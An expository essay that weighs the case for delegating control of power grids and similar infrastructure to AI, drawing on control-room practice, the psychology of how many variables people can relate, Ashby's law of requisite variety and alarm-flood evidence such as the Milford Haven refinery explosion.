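# Delegating the Control of Large Infrastructure to AI: The Limits of Human Oversight

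## Control rooms, AI and the argument for delegation

Power grids, data networks and supply chains are large, interconnected systems that need constant monitoring and adjustment. Machines already do much of this work, overseen by people in control rooms. Delegating control to AI means letting a system with a learned model make some of the decisions those people still make. The usual argument for delegation is that the infrastructure has become too complicated, and changes too fast, for people to run.

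The electricity grid illustrates well what such a handover would involve, and its problems are fairly typical. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, compared electricity, railways and air traffic and found their decisions much alike. After a disturbance, operators must search a very large set of possible actions with little time and conflicting goals.

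### Inside a transmission control room

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to the local networks that serve homes and businesses. In North America, 180 organisations operate parts of it. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical control room at a mid-sized organisation, where a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor work in view of a wall-sized diagram of the network.

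Sensors across the grid measure voltages, power flows and the positions of switches. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers thousands of these readings every few seconds and carries operators' commands back to the equipment. The energy management system is software that turns the readings into information operators can use. One of its programs, the state estimator, works out the most likely condition of the whole grid from incomplete and sometimes wrong readings. Another, contingency analysis, removes one line, transformer or generator at a time from a model of the grid and calculates whether the rest would stay within their limits. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires a reliability assessment at least every 30 minutes, and most companies do one every five minutes. In the western grid, a single run can cover more than 9,000 possible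 failures.

Anderson and colleagues give an example from a training simulator in which three lines join the Seattle and Renton substations. One line is out of service, and the other two each carry about 70% of their limit. The operator reasons that if either line failed, the other would have to carry both loads, or about 140% of its limit. A protective relay would then disconnect it, its load would shift to other lines, and a cascade could begin, in which each failure overloads or disconnects other parts. The contingency analysis calculates an overload of 34.8%, close to the operator's mental estimate of 40%. The operator acts before either line fails.

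The operator first tries the free remedies, which are switching capacitors or reactors to raise or lower the voltage, changing the voltage settings of generators, and switching a line in or out. If those fail, the operator can take measures that cost money: changing the output of power stations, starting or stopping them, curtailing wind and solar power, or rescheduling exchanges with neighbouring grids. The last resort is load shedding, or cutting customers off. For the most dangerous violations, the operator has 15 minutes. Some commands travel through SCADA, but others require a crew to drive to a substation and turn a crank. People still perform most control actions and coordinate them by talking to one another.

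### The layers of control

Operators are only one layer of control, and a slow one. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, which in North America should be 60 hertz. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply and the frequency falls. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) sorts the responses by time scale. The table uses the same order and adds a last row for planning, based on the description by Anderson and colleagues.

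| Layer | Time scale | What happens | What or who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Spinning generators give up stored energy, which slows the fall in frequency | Physics |
| Primary control | 10–60 seconds | Governors, the speed controls on generators, raise output; relays cut off some customers if the frequency falls too far | Local devices with preset rules |
| Secondary control | 1–10 minutes | Generators bring the frequency back to normal | Central software, with manual adjustments by dispatchers |
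| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Reserves move into place for the next failure | Dispatchers |
| Planning | A day ahead or more | Engineers and coordinators study planned outages and set limits | People, with simulations |

The time scales overlap. Governors begin to respond within milliseconds to seconds, long before an operator could.

Secondary control is a good illustration of how much a plain formula can do. Software called automatic generation control recalculates the error of each grid area at least every six seconds. Leaving aside a small correction for faulty meters, the formula is:

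error = (actual exchange − scheduled exchange) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

Exchange is the power that flows between the area and its neighbours, with inflow counted as negative. B is the area's share of the duty to support the frequency, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, and is also negative. Suppose an area has bought 300 megawatts but is drawing 310, the frequency is 60.01 hertz, and B is −50. The first part of the formula gives −10 and the second adds 5, so the error is −5, which means the area is generating 5 megawatts too little. The software calculates this without human involvement and can signal the area's generators to make up the difference.

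### Supervisory control, fixed automation and AI controllers

Engineers call this division of labour supervisory control. Machines handle moment-to-moment control, while a person sets goals, watches and intervenes. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, give the term a strict and a broad sense. In the strict sense, the computer senses, acts and corrects itself with only general authority from the person, as in automatic generation control. The broad sense also includes computers that condense data into displays or turn an operator's command into detailed steps.

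In either case, the supervisor works in a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the result. Sheridan and Hennessy already assumed in 1984 that the supervisor of a complex system could not be aware of everything in it at once. They proposed a better computer assistant that would show only the information a decision needs, flag the conditions that need attention, and suggest what to do.

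Governors, relays and automatic generation control are fixed automation, which follows rules that people wrote in advance. The optimisation software that finds the cheapest mix of power stations within the network's limits is also fixed automation, because engineers wrote down its goal and every constraint, though its answers may surprise an operator. *Assured autonomy* (2025) describes the whole grid as already running on explicit conditions like these: supply must equal demand, lines must stay within their limits, and the grid must remain stable after any credible failure.

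An AI controller chooses its actions with a learned model instead. The model may be a neural network trained for one task or a language-model agent, a program in which a language model plans a series of steps and calls on other software to carry them out. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power-system research from models for forecasting and control towards such agents. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), for example, connects them to a grid simulator so that an engineer can request a study in ordinary language. These agents only run studies, so they are not controllers until their choices operate the equipment.

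Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, a proposed framework for agents in energy systems, point out that engineers can freeze a trained network, test it at length and approve that exact version, much as they approve a piece of equipment. An agent has no fixed version to approve, because what it does in a given cycle depends on what it has just read, what it remembers, which tools it holds and which other agents it calls on. An agent may also relax a limit when a problem has no solution within the limits, whereas a trained network with a fixed list of actions cannot change the problem. Zhang and colleagues base their argument more on the design of these systems than on experience with them, because the few prototypes in the energy sector have run only on simulators.

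### Watching, diagnosing, choosing and acting

"Control" covers several jobs, and a grid company can hand over one without the others. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic.

In the control room described above, SCADA does nearly all the watching. In diagnosis, software calculates what a failure would do and the operator judges whether the result makes sense. Outside the fast layers, people do most of the choosing. Acting involves both remote commands and crews in trucks.

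Control room operators have so far used AI mainly for advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of real-time insights and recommendations for its staff. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission control room. It presents the evidence for and against a range of remedies and leaves the choice to the operator, which is meant to discourage operators from blindly accepting or rejecting what it proposes.

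Zhang and colleagues doubt that an agent's work divides so neatly. They argue that an agent that cannot gather its own evidence is only a script that calls a solver, and that one that cannot act produces only a plan, leaving the operator to work out a safe order for every switching step. They conclude that a company will gain little unless it hands over the whole loop. Their argument rests on the structure of the job, not on a trial comparing partial agents with complete ones. It also leaves room for people, who can still approve or block the agent's actions even when it performs every step in the loop.

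### Where the person stands

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, set out three such arrangements.

With a **human in the loop**, the AI takes no action until a person approves it. Sharma and Pursiainen put service restoration in this category because an error could do major harm. After a grid blackout, for example, the AI might propose the order in which to reconnect lines, and the operator would have to approve each step.

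With a **human on the loop**, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or override it. This suits steady operation. For example, an AI controller might switch capacitors through the day to keep the voltage stable, and the operator would step in only if the controller misread the situation.

With a **human in command**, people set the goals, the limits and the rules for when the AI must refer a decision to them, and the AI acts within those bounds. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve this arrangement for crises, where the trade-offs are political and ethical as much as technical. In a severe power shortage, officials might decide that hospitals must keep their power and that no district may lose it for more than two hours, and the AI would then choose which lines to disconnect.

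The distinction that matters most to them is between approval and override. An operator in the loop is part of every decision, while an operator on the loop affects a decision only by noticing a problem in time. If safeguards are built into the design, they also allow operation with no person in the loop, both for routine work and for jobs such as stopping a cascade, where people are physically too slow.

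Zhang and colleagues base the choice on how quickly decisions must be made. For plans a day ahead, a person can review everything the agent produces. For rescheduling power stations within the day, which runs in fifteen-minute cycles, they think full review would overwhelm the operator, who instead gives approval at selected checkpoints. For voltage control, which takes seconds to minutes, the person only maintains an operating envelope, a set of hard limits on what the agent may do, and the agent alerts the person when it leaves them. Such limits are worth little unless something other than the agent enforces them. Zhang and colleagues keep agents out of the fastest protection loops because those need behaviour that engineers can predict and test exactly.

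### The argument in four premises

The case for delegation, in its general form, runs as follows.

1. People can keep track of only a few interacting variables at once.
2. Large infrastructure systems have far more, and they change faster than people can respond.
3. AI can handle that many variables at that speed.
4. The gains outweigh the losses in reliability, accountability and understanding.

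Therefore, people should delegate the control of these systems to AI.

Parts of this argument are common among engineers. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), on data centres and the networks and power supplies behind them, comes close to stating the first three premises. It argues that operators cannot reliably manage power draw, temperature, the carbon intensity of the grid, the load on optical links, the placement of computing work and water permits all together under tight timing. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020), writing from the French grid company RTE, found that trying to "supervise everything" on dozens of screens no longer scales, and expected the volume of relevant data to grow a hundredfold to a thousandfold. CIGRÉ, an international association of power engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing mental load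 among the problems that AI might ease. Zhang and colleagues add that the work of dispatch grows with the size of the system and that the number of licensed dispatchers cannot keep pace.

These writers don't all draw the same conclusion. Marot and colleagues want an AI assistant, because they think only people could reasonably provide the coordination, responsibility and explanations that a grid requires. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, agents propose actions within limits and people decide policy. Delegating control can mean anything from letting AI watch for faults to letting it switch lines without approval, and the more control is delegated, the more evidence each premise needs.

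Evidence for the premise about human limits would have to come from experiments and from observation of operators at work. Laboratory experiments can test how many variables a person can relate at once. But operators are trained, and the one in the Seattle–Renton example had reduced a network problem to adding two percentages, so the tests would have to cover experts with their usual displays and software as well as volunteers without them.

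The claim that infrastructure is too large for human operators to control is separate from the claim that it is too fast. The first depends on how many variables an operator must weigh together. A count of sensors doesn't measure this, because many readings move together or have no bearing on the decision. Supporting the second claim would require records of real disturbances that show how long the events took, how long operators needed, and how much governors and relays had already handled.

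To show that AI can handle these systems, someone has to test it on a live system or a simulator close to one, and compare it with both skilled operators and good fixed automation. If they compared it only with operators, they could credit AI with gains that a written rule would also have delivered. Zhang and colleagues want the evidence for greater autonomy to come from rare operating conditions, not from a long run of uneventful hours.

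The last premise needs figures for both the benefits and the drawbacks of delegation. The benefits are savings and avoided outages. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of congested transmission lines in the United States at more than $20 billion a year, and expects AI to recover some of the unused capacity by adjusting line limits to the weather. The drawbacks depend on how often the AI fails, how large the failures are, what share of them supervisors catch, what skills operators keep, and whether anyone can explain a decision and answer for it afterwards. These quantities have no common unit, so anyone who asserts the premise also has to say how many small faults avoided would make up for one large blackout, and what a clear line of responsibility is worth.

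## How many variables a person can hold in mind

The argument for delegation starts from a limit on human thought. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford, Baker, McCredden and Bain, 2005) reports the most direct evidence for that limit, from an experiment in which people tried to interpret bar graphs.

### The graph experiment

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. Each problem showed a graph of invented results on an everyday topic, such as which cakes people prefer, beside an incomplete description. Participants had to complete the description to match the graph.

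The graphs showed statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. If people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake, there is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If that difference in preference is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way. A four-way interaction adds another variable, such as whether the cake is rich or low-fat, and a five-way interaction adds one more. Every variable had two values, so each new one doubled the number of bars.

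The experimenters chose interactions because they are hard to split up. People normally get through a complicated task by dividing it into steps or merging several details into one. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press release on the study, gives the example of a baker who treats creaming the butter, sugar and egg as a single step. Neither method works well for interactions, because the correct description depends on all the variables together. Someone who looks only at the iced cakes can see how freshness and flavour interact in those, but learns nothing about whether plain cakes follow the same pattern.

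A four-way graph also has more bars and words than a three-way graph, which could make it harder regardless of the number of variables. To rule this out, the experimenters compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, which had eight bars in total, and one four-way problem with a pair of three-way problems. In both comparisons, the amount to read stayed about the same and only the number of variables to relate at once changed.

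In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and less confident in their answers. One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance. The experimenters concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

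Thirty people is a small sample, but *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) used the same kind of problem with 86 college students and found the same trend up to four-way interactions, though it didn't test five-way ones. Each student solved two problems of each type by choosing from four options, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The percentages below combine two groups of students who had done different warm-up exercises.

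| Problem | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Two two-way interactions | 92% | 24 seconds |
| One three-way interaction | 84% | 36 seconds |
| Two three-way interactions | 84% | 52 seconds |
| One four-way interaction | 72% | 65 seconds |

Accuracy declined gradually. The students solved most of the four-way problems, though they said they knew little about interactions beforehand. The text and graph stayed on the screen until the students answered, so they didn't need to memorise the data. They had difficulty relating the pieces to one another even with everything in view, so a control room's wall display wouldn't remove that difficulty.

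People might be able to interpret a five-way interaction with pencil and paper. With two values per variable, its graph has 32 bars, and anyone who knows the method can work it out in 31 easy subtractions, first between pairs of bars, then between pairs of the results, and so on. The experiment therefore measured how many variables people can relate in their heads, which is fewer than they can work out with tools and time.

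### What the number four counts

Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) set out the theory behind the experiment in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. They measure the complexity of a mental step by the number of variables a person must relate at once. For example, someone who chooses a restaurant based only on money relates two variables, money and restaurant. If money matters less on an important occasion, the importance of the occasion is a third variable. If hunger changes the effect of both, it is a fourth. They proposed that people can handle about one relation among four variables at a time, and called this a soft limit.

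Their count includes the result, the restaurant, as well as its causes. Counted the same way, a four-way interaction has five variables, the four features of the cake and the strength of the preference, but the 2005 study counts only the features. The limit is therefore three or four causes, depending on the paper, and is not a precise constant.

The limit on how many variables a person can hold in mind applies to each step of a task, however many steps there are. Halford and colleagues point out that counting peas in a box takes many steps but makes little demand at any one time. They define the complexity of a task as the complexity of its hardest step, when a person uses the easiest strategy available.

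Sometimes the hardest step is finding a way to divide the problem. One example is a puzzle from the psychologist John Sweller: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this surprisingly difficult because they must relate several days to one another before they can begin. Once they see that the day before yesterday was Sunday, they can easily work out that today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. A written procedure helps an operator in the same way, because an engineer has already divided the problem.

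### Chunks, categories and moving objects

The best-known number in this field is seven, from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 review, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The number refers to several limits that happened to fall near seven, not to variables, and Miller warned readers against treating those limits as one process.

Miller examined how many items people can repeat immediately after hearing them. He measured information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. People can repeat about seven random decimal digits, which together contain about 23 bits. A random English word contains about 10 bits, so if memory held a fixed number of bits, people could repeat only two or three words, but they can repeat about five. Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly fixed number of chunks. A chunk is several pieces of information that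 a person has learned to treat as one, so people can remember more by packing more into each chunk. Miller described a man who learned to convert strings of zeros and ones into larger units, much as one might remember 101 as 5. The man could then repeat 40 zeros and ones.

People are also limited in how finely they can judge a single quantity. Listeners who heard one tone at a time and identified it by number rarely confused four different tones, but made many mistakes with fourteen. Across pitch, loudness, saltiness, size and other qualities, people could distinguish about 6.5 categories on average, or 2.6 bits. They did best with the position of a pointer on a line, distinguishing 10 to 15 positions. Control rooms largely avoid this limit by displaying readings as numbers.

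Later research lowered the estimate for memory. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed a wide range of experiments and put the capacity at three to five chunks, describing Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Part of the difference comes from silent rehearsal. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment by Chen and Cowan in which people who were prevented from rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a familiar pair of words.

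Psychologists still disagree about why the limit exists. As *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* explains, one theory is that memory has about four slots, so people lose whatever doesn't fit. Under the rival theory, there is no fixed limit on the number of items, but each added item makes the memory of the others less precise. An operator with too much to remember would forget some readings entirely under the first theory and remember all of them vaguely under the second.

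Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found evidence that when people have more items to remember, their memory for the links between items suffers most. As word lists grew longer, people made more errors, but they mostly confused one word on the list with another and very rarely chose one that wasn't on it. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which belonged where. The equivalent mistake in a control room would be to remember that two lines are near their limits and that one is out of service, but to mix up which is which.

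Tracking moving objects is a different ability. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988) showed people a screen of identical shapes, briefly marked some as targets, and then set all the shapes moving at random. People could track about four or five targets. They didn't have to relate the targets to one another, or know anything about them except that they were targets.

These limits are easy to confuse because they are all small and several are close to four. But someone can remember four words without seeing any connection between them, or follow four dots without being able to predict where any of them will go. The first premise of the argument for delegation is about a limit on interacting variables, which only the graph experiments tested.

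### What the limit means for operators

An operator who can hold only four variables in mind can still run more than four devices if the devices don't affect one another, because the operator can attend to each in turn. How many devices one person can cover then depends mainly on how much time each one needs.

Even when devices interact, the operator may not have to relate many of them at once. In the Seattle–Renton example, the operator added the loads on two lines to estimate what one would carry if the other failed. Halford, Wilson and Phillips class addition in *Relational knowledge* as a relation among three variables, the two numbers and their sum. This calculation was therefore within the limit, although the network was far larger.

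Operators reduce problems to this size partly through training. The graph experiment used unfamiliar problems so that participants could not rely on chunks they already had, whereas operators spend years acquiring them. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* describes a computer model of how experts read two-way interaction graphs. The model stores familiar visual patterns with their meanings, so it can recognise a pattern and retrieve the interpretation. An experienced operator might similarly recognise a group of voltages and flows as a heavily loaded corridor and remember what usually relieves it.

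Displays also chunk some variables for the people reading them. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients' planning, uses the example of speed. Speed is distance divided by time, a relation among three variables, but a dial reduces it to the position of one pointer. That is enough for a driver who only wants to know the current speed, but the dial alone can't show how distance and time produced the reading or how a longer route would change the journey time.

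Operators can also divide the work, within a control room and between the companies that run neighbouring parts of the grid. Each person then has fewer variables to consider, provided the parts can be handled separately.

Training doesn't remove the effect of complexity altogether. Researchers applied Halford's measure to air traffic control by asking 22 controllers to find and resolve conflicts between aircraft on still displays. The complexity of the relations between pairs of aircraft explained a substantial part of the differences in how difficult the controllers found the problems and how long they took. The controllers were doing a familiar kind of task, so the study is closer to control-room work than the test with the cake graphs is. It does not establish that experts are limited to four variables, however.

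The better argument for delegation is that people chunk variables and divide work according to past experience, and these groupings can fail when distant parts of a system interact in a new way. Halford and colleagues say that when people chunk variables, they lose access to some of the relations inside the chunk. This is harmless as long as those relations stay the same.

Suppose operators know that switching out a line in the north of their region safely relieves an overload there. One evening the wind in the south is unusually strong, a power station in the east is closed for repairs, and a neighbouring grid is importing more than usual. Together, these conditions change how power flows through the region, so the same switching operation would overload a line hundreds of kilometres away. None of the three is dangerous alone. The operator has to relate all three to the switching operation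 and its result, which makes five variables. Dividing the region between two operators wouldn't help, because each would see a normal situation in their own half.

People in this position may not realise that they have left something out. Halford told the University of Queensland that an overloaded worker may fall back on "a simplified version of the task" and so make the wrong decision. He thought this most likely under time pressure or in unusual combinations of circumstances. In an earlier University of Queensland announcement (1998), he said that overloaded operators typically have the knowledge and skill they need but must combine too much information in a single decision. If he is right, more training in the individual parts of the task would prevent few of these errors.

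But the operator in the example has the help of contingency analysis, a form of fixed automation. It doesn't rely on the operator's experience, so it can find the distant overload even if the combination has never occurred before. The limit on human thought is a good reason to give operators software that calculates interactions, which grid companies did long ago. It is a reason to let AI choose the actions only where that choice involves more interacting variables than a person can relate, and where neither a written rule nor ordinary optimisation software can reduce them. The laboratory experiments can't show how often that happens, which would require a study of actual operating decisions.

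### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Psychology describes the limits of one possible controller. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived a limit that applies to any controller, human or machine, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He called it the law of requisite variety. Variety is the number of different states something can take. If V(D) is the number of possible disturbances, V(R) the number of responses available and V(O) the number of outcomes that remain under the best possible control, then:

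V(O) ≥ V(D) ÷ V(R)

In bits, the division becomes a subtraction:

log₂ V(O) ≥ log₂ V(D) − log₂ V(R)

Suppose a small grid may be short of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 megawatts, which gives eight possible disturbances, or 3 bits. The controller can call on reserves of 0, 20, 40 or 60 megawatts, which gives four responses, or 2 bits. Under the law, at least 8 ÷ 4 = 2 outcomes must remain, or 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The table shows the best the controller can do without overshooting.

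| Shortage (MW) | Reserve used (MW) | Shortage left (MW) | Reserve left (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10 | 0 | 0 or 10 | 60 |
| 20 or 30 | 20 | 0 or 10 | 40 |
| 40 or 50 | 40 | 0 or 10 | 20 |
| 60 or 70 | 60 | 0 or 10 | 0 |

With only four amounts of reserve to choose from, the controller cannot bring all eight possible shortages to zero. Each amount exactly cancels only one shortage, so four amounts can cancel at most four. The controller would need eight amounts to cancel every shortage.

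The law in this form assumes that, for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Real systems often need fewer responses than this implies, because the inertia of spinning generators absorbs part of a disturbance before any controller acts, and a grid only has to stay within its limits. If a shortage of 10 megawatts is harmless, for example, four responses are enough.

The controller must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. Suppose the operator's gauge shows only whether the shortage is below 40 megawatts. The operator still has four responses but can match only two of them to the gauge's two readings. At least four outcomes then remain, because 8 ÷ 2 = 4. A person who can't relate the variables that distinguish one disturbance from another has much the same problem, because some of the available responses are useless if the person doesn't know when to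 use them.

This connects the psychological limit to control, but it doesn't show that the controller has to be an AI. The required variety can come from the whole control system, including every governor and relay. A governor follows one simple rule to match its generator's output to any small change in frequency, so it supplies a great deal of variety without learning anything. Having enough responses is necessary for control but not sufficient, because an AI controller with a million possible actions can still choose the wrong one.

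### How control systems reduce variety, and what they discard

Infrastructure companies reduce the variety an operator faces in two main ways. The first is hierarchy, in which lower layers of control handle most disturbances and leave the rest to the layer above. If software chose the reserves in the example, the operator would face two situations instead of eight: no shortage, or a shortage of 10 megawatts. One extra response, such as buying 10 megawatts from a neighbour, would cover the remaining shortage.

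The operator would not see how much reserve the software had used. Every row of the table ends with the same shortage, 0 or 10 megawatts, but the remaining reserve falls from 60 megawatts to nothing. An operator who saw only the remaining shortage could not tell an evening with ample reserve from one on which the next failure would cut customers off. Showing the remaining reserve as well would solve this problem, but it would give the operator another variable to consider.

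The other method is aggregation, which combines many readings into one, such as the area error used in automatic generation control. The area in the earlier calculation, which was drawing 310 megawatts at 60.01 hertz, would have had the same error of −5 megawatts if it had been drawing 305 at exactly 60 hertz. The difference doesn't affect the immediate decision, because the area should generate 5 megawatts more in both cases. But someone who sees only the error can't tell whether the wider grid has too much power or how heavily individual lines are loaded. Two power stations could each supply the missing 5 megawatts, but one of them might overload a line in doing so.

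A good aggregate therefore discards only what the decision doesn't need, and its designers have to judge that in advance. Contingency analysis involves a similar judgment. A run that tests 9,000 failures one at a time can produce a list of dangerous ones short enough for an operator to read. Those failures also form about 40 million pairs. In most pairs, the two failures are too far apart to affect each other, and engineers select some of the plausible pairs for separate study. If the list is empty, the operator knows that none of the 9,000 failures would cause a violation by itself, but has learned almost nothing about the pairs that nobody selected.

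## How many alarms and systems an operator can handle

The people in the graph experiments worked at their own pace, but control room operators have to respond to failures as they happen. A decision that is easy to make once every five minutes may be impossible to make every ten seconds. Process engineers have measured how many alarms an operator can answer in a given time, and robotics researchers have studied how many semi-independent machines one person can look after.

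### The industry's limits on alarms

The international standards define an alarm as a signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction or abnormal condition requiring a timely response. *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices* (Bhatt, Patel and colleagues, 2017) counts anything from an immediate response to one within 30 minutes as timely. A message that needs no action isn't an alarm in this sense, even if it appears on the same screen as alarms.

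Process plants such as refineries generally accept the alarm limits in EEMUA 191, a guide first published in 1999 by Britain's Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, and ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, an article in Chemical Processing by the engineers David Strobhar and Craig Harvey, gives both sets of limits. The table shows them as alarms per operator in ten minutes.

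| Situation | EEMUA 191 | ISA-18.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 is the goal, 2 is manageable, 5 is probably too demanding | 1 to 2 |
| After an upset | Fewer than 10 is manageable, more than 20 is hard to cope with | Fewer than 10 |

In normal operation, about 150 alarms a day is an acceptable load for an operator, and about 300 is the most one can manage.

In a passage quoted by the safety engineering firm exida, ISA-18.2 bases these limits on the time an operator needs to detect an alarm, diagnose the situation, correct it and check that the correction worked. Alarms are also supposed to take up only part of a shift. One of exida's customers rates workload as good if alarms take 10% of an operator's time and excellent if they take 4%. The limits for normal operation therefore leave room for planned work and are not estimates of the fastest rate at which a person can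 answer alarms.

Many plants exceed the alarm limits. Strobhar and Harvey cite a survey of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, slightly above the ISA limit. A study by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found an average of five. For 95% of the consoles in the HSE study, the monthly peak averaged between 31 and 50 alarms in ten minutes.

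### Testing the limits on working operators

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of operating companies and automation suppliers, commissioned Louisiana State University to test whether the accepted limits were right using a pipeline simulator.

The first participants were engineering and construction management students, who dealt with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. They responded equally quickly at every rate up to ten and significantly more slowly at 20. A display that grouped the alarms by priority reduced the delay. But the students worked for only ten minutes at a time, and a third of their alarms were high-priority, a far larger share than a plant should produce.

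The second study tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers, who worked for 60 minutes at 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per ten minutes. The alarms followed the mix that the guidance recommends, with 5% high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest.

At 15 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 40 seconds, so an operator who needs 19 seconds for each is busy about half the time. At 30 alarms per ten minutes, a new one arrives every 20 seconds, and an operator who needs 26 seconds for each can answer about 23 of them, leaving seven waiting. Low-priority alarms did begin to back up at this rate, because the operators spent less time on them to keep up with the high- and medium-priority ones.

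The professionals fell behind only when alarms came at three times the ISA limit for an upset, a rate 50% higher than the one EEMUA calls hard to cope with. Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the accepted limits are conservative and that experienced operators could probably handle more. They also warn that an alarm rate means little unless the operator's other work is specified. Their participants had no other work, while real operators also have to telephone field crews, adjust the equipment and keep records.

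The professionals also did part of the students' test. At 10 alarms in 10 minutes, the two groups performed about equally well, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. So an operator's experience may not show until something goes wrong.

These results measure how quickly people respond to alarms, but during an upset operators also have to work out the cause. An operator could answer 25 alarms promptly, one at a time, without realising that a single closed valve had caused them all.

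### The Milford Haven explosion

An alarm flood is a burst of alarms that arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. A closed valve caused one of the best-known accidents involving an alarm flood, at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. That morning, an electrical storm disturbed the refinery, and lightning started a fire. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how staff shut down one unit after another but kept the catalytic cracker running. About five hours later, the cracker released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded.

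The outlet valve of a process vessel had closed, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which leads to the stack where a refinery burns off unwanted gas. The flare system could not handle that much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke.

In its full 1997 investigation report, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators had divided them evenly, each would have faced about 125 alarms in ten minutes, four times the highest rate in the Louisiana experiment. Dividing alarms evenly also requires each one to reach only the operator responsible for it. When several operators share one alarm horn, exida points out, each has to stop and check whether a new alarm is theirs.

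The operators didn't notice that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. To notice this, they would have had to compare the flow in with the flow out and distrust the valve reading. HSE found that the control panel graphics gave no adequate overview of the process, and that too many alarms made the operators less effective.

The alarm flood was one of several causes. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a change made to the plant without assessing its consequences, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Even with fewer alarms, an operator would still have had a false valve reading and a poor display.

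The accident is good evidence that people can't diagnose a fault while hundreds of alarms arrive, but weaker evidence for using an AI controller. Fixed automation could have revealed the problem by comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out, provided the flow meters worked. An AI controller that relied on the valve reading might have made the same mistake as the operators.

### Alarm counts from a grid control centre

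Grid operators can receive even more messages a day, though far fewer of them matter. Bhatt and colleagues present records from one switching desk at FirstEnergy, an American electricity company. The desk received 275,565 alarms in 181 days, or about 1,520 a day. Almost half of the alarms only signaled that something had returned to normal. FirstEnergy's own average, 786 a day, probably excludes these but is still more than twice the maximum of 300.

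The desk was in an alarm flood 26.3% of the time. FirstEnergy defined a flood as ten or more alarms in ten minutes. On the worst day the desk received 6,467 alarms, an average of 45 every ten minutes for 24 hours. The professionals in the Louisiana experiment fell behind within an hour at a rate well below that.

Only some of the 6,467 messages FirstEnergy's operators received that day were about problems they needed to investigate. Bhatt and colleagues explain that grid control centres send three kinds of message to the same scrolling list: alarms that need action, information about the state of the system, and equipment data meant for someone else. More than a third of FirstEnergy's messages concerned communication links, and others reported open doors. One device at one substation and one transformer alarm together produced about a fifth of the total.

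The count therefore overstates how many decisions the operators had to make, but they still had to pick out the messages that mattered. The company concluded that it was asking them to decide which alarms to ignore. An operator who has learned to ignore most messages may also ignore one that needs action.

### How much better alarm design can remove

If most messages need no decision, a company can remove much of its operators' workload without delegating any control. FirstEnergy could repair the devices that repeatedly send the same alarm, stop reporting returns to normal as alarms, and move system status information to a separate window. Bhatt and colleagues say the separate window doesn't require a new or upgraded energy management system.

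Alarm floods in nuclear power stations are a harder test for operators, because they come from real upsets. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003) reports that hundreds of alarms often sound in the first few minutes after a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. Operators typically have to ignore these alarms at first, so they are mainly a distraction.

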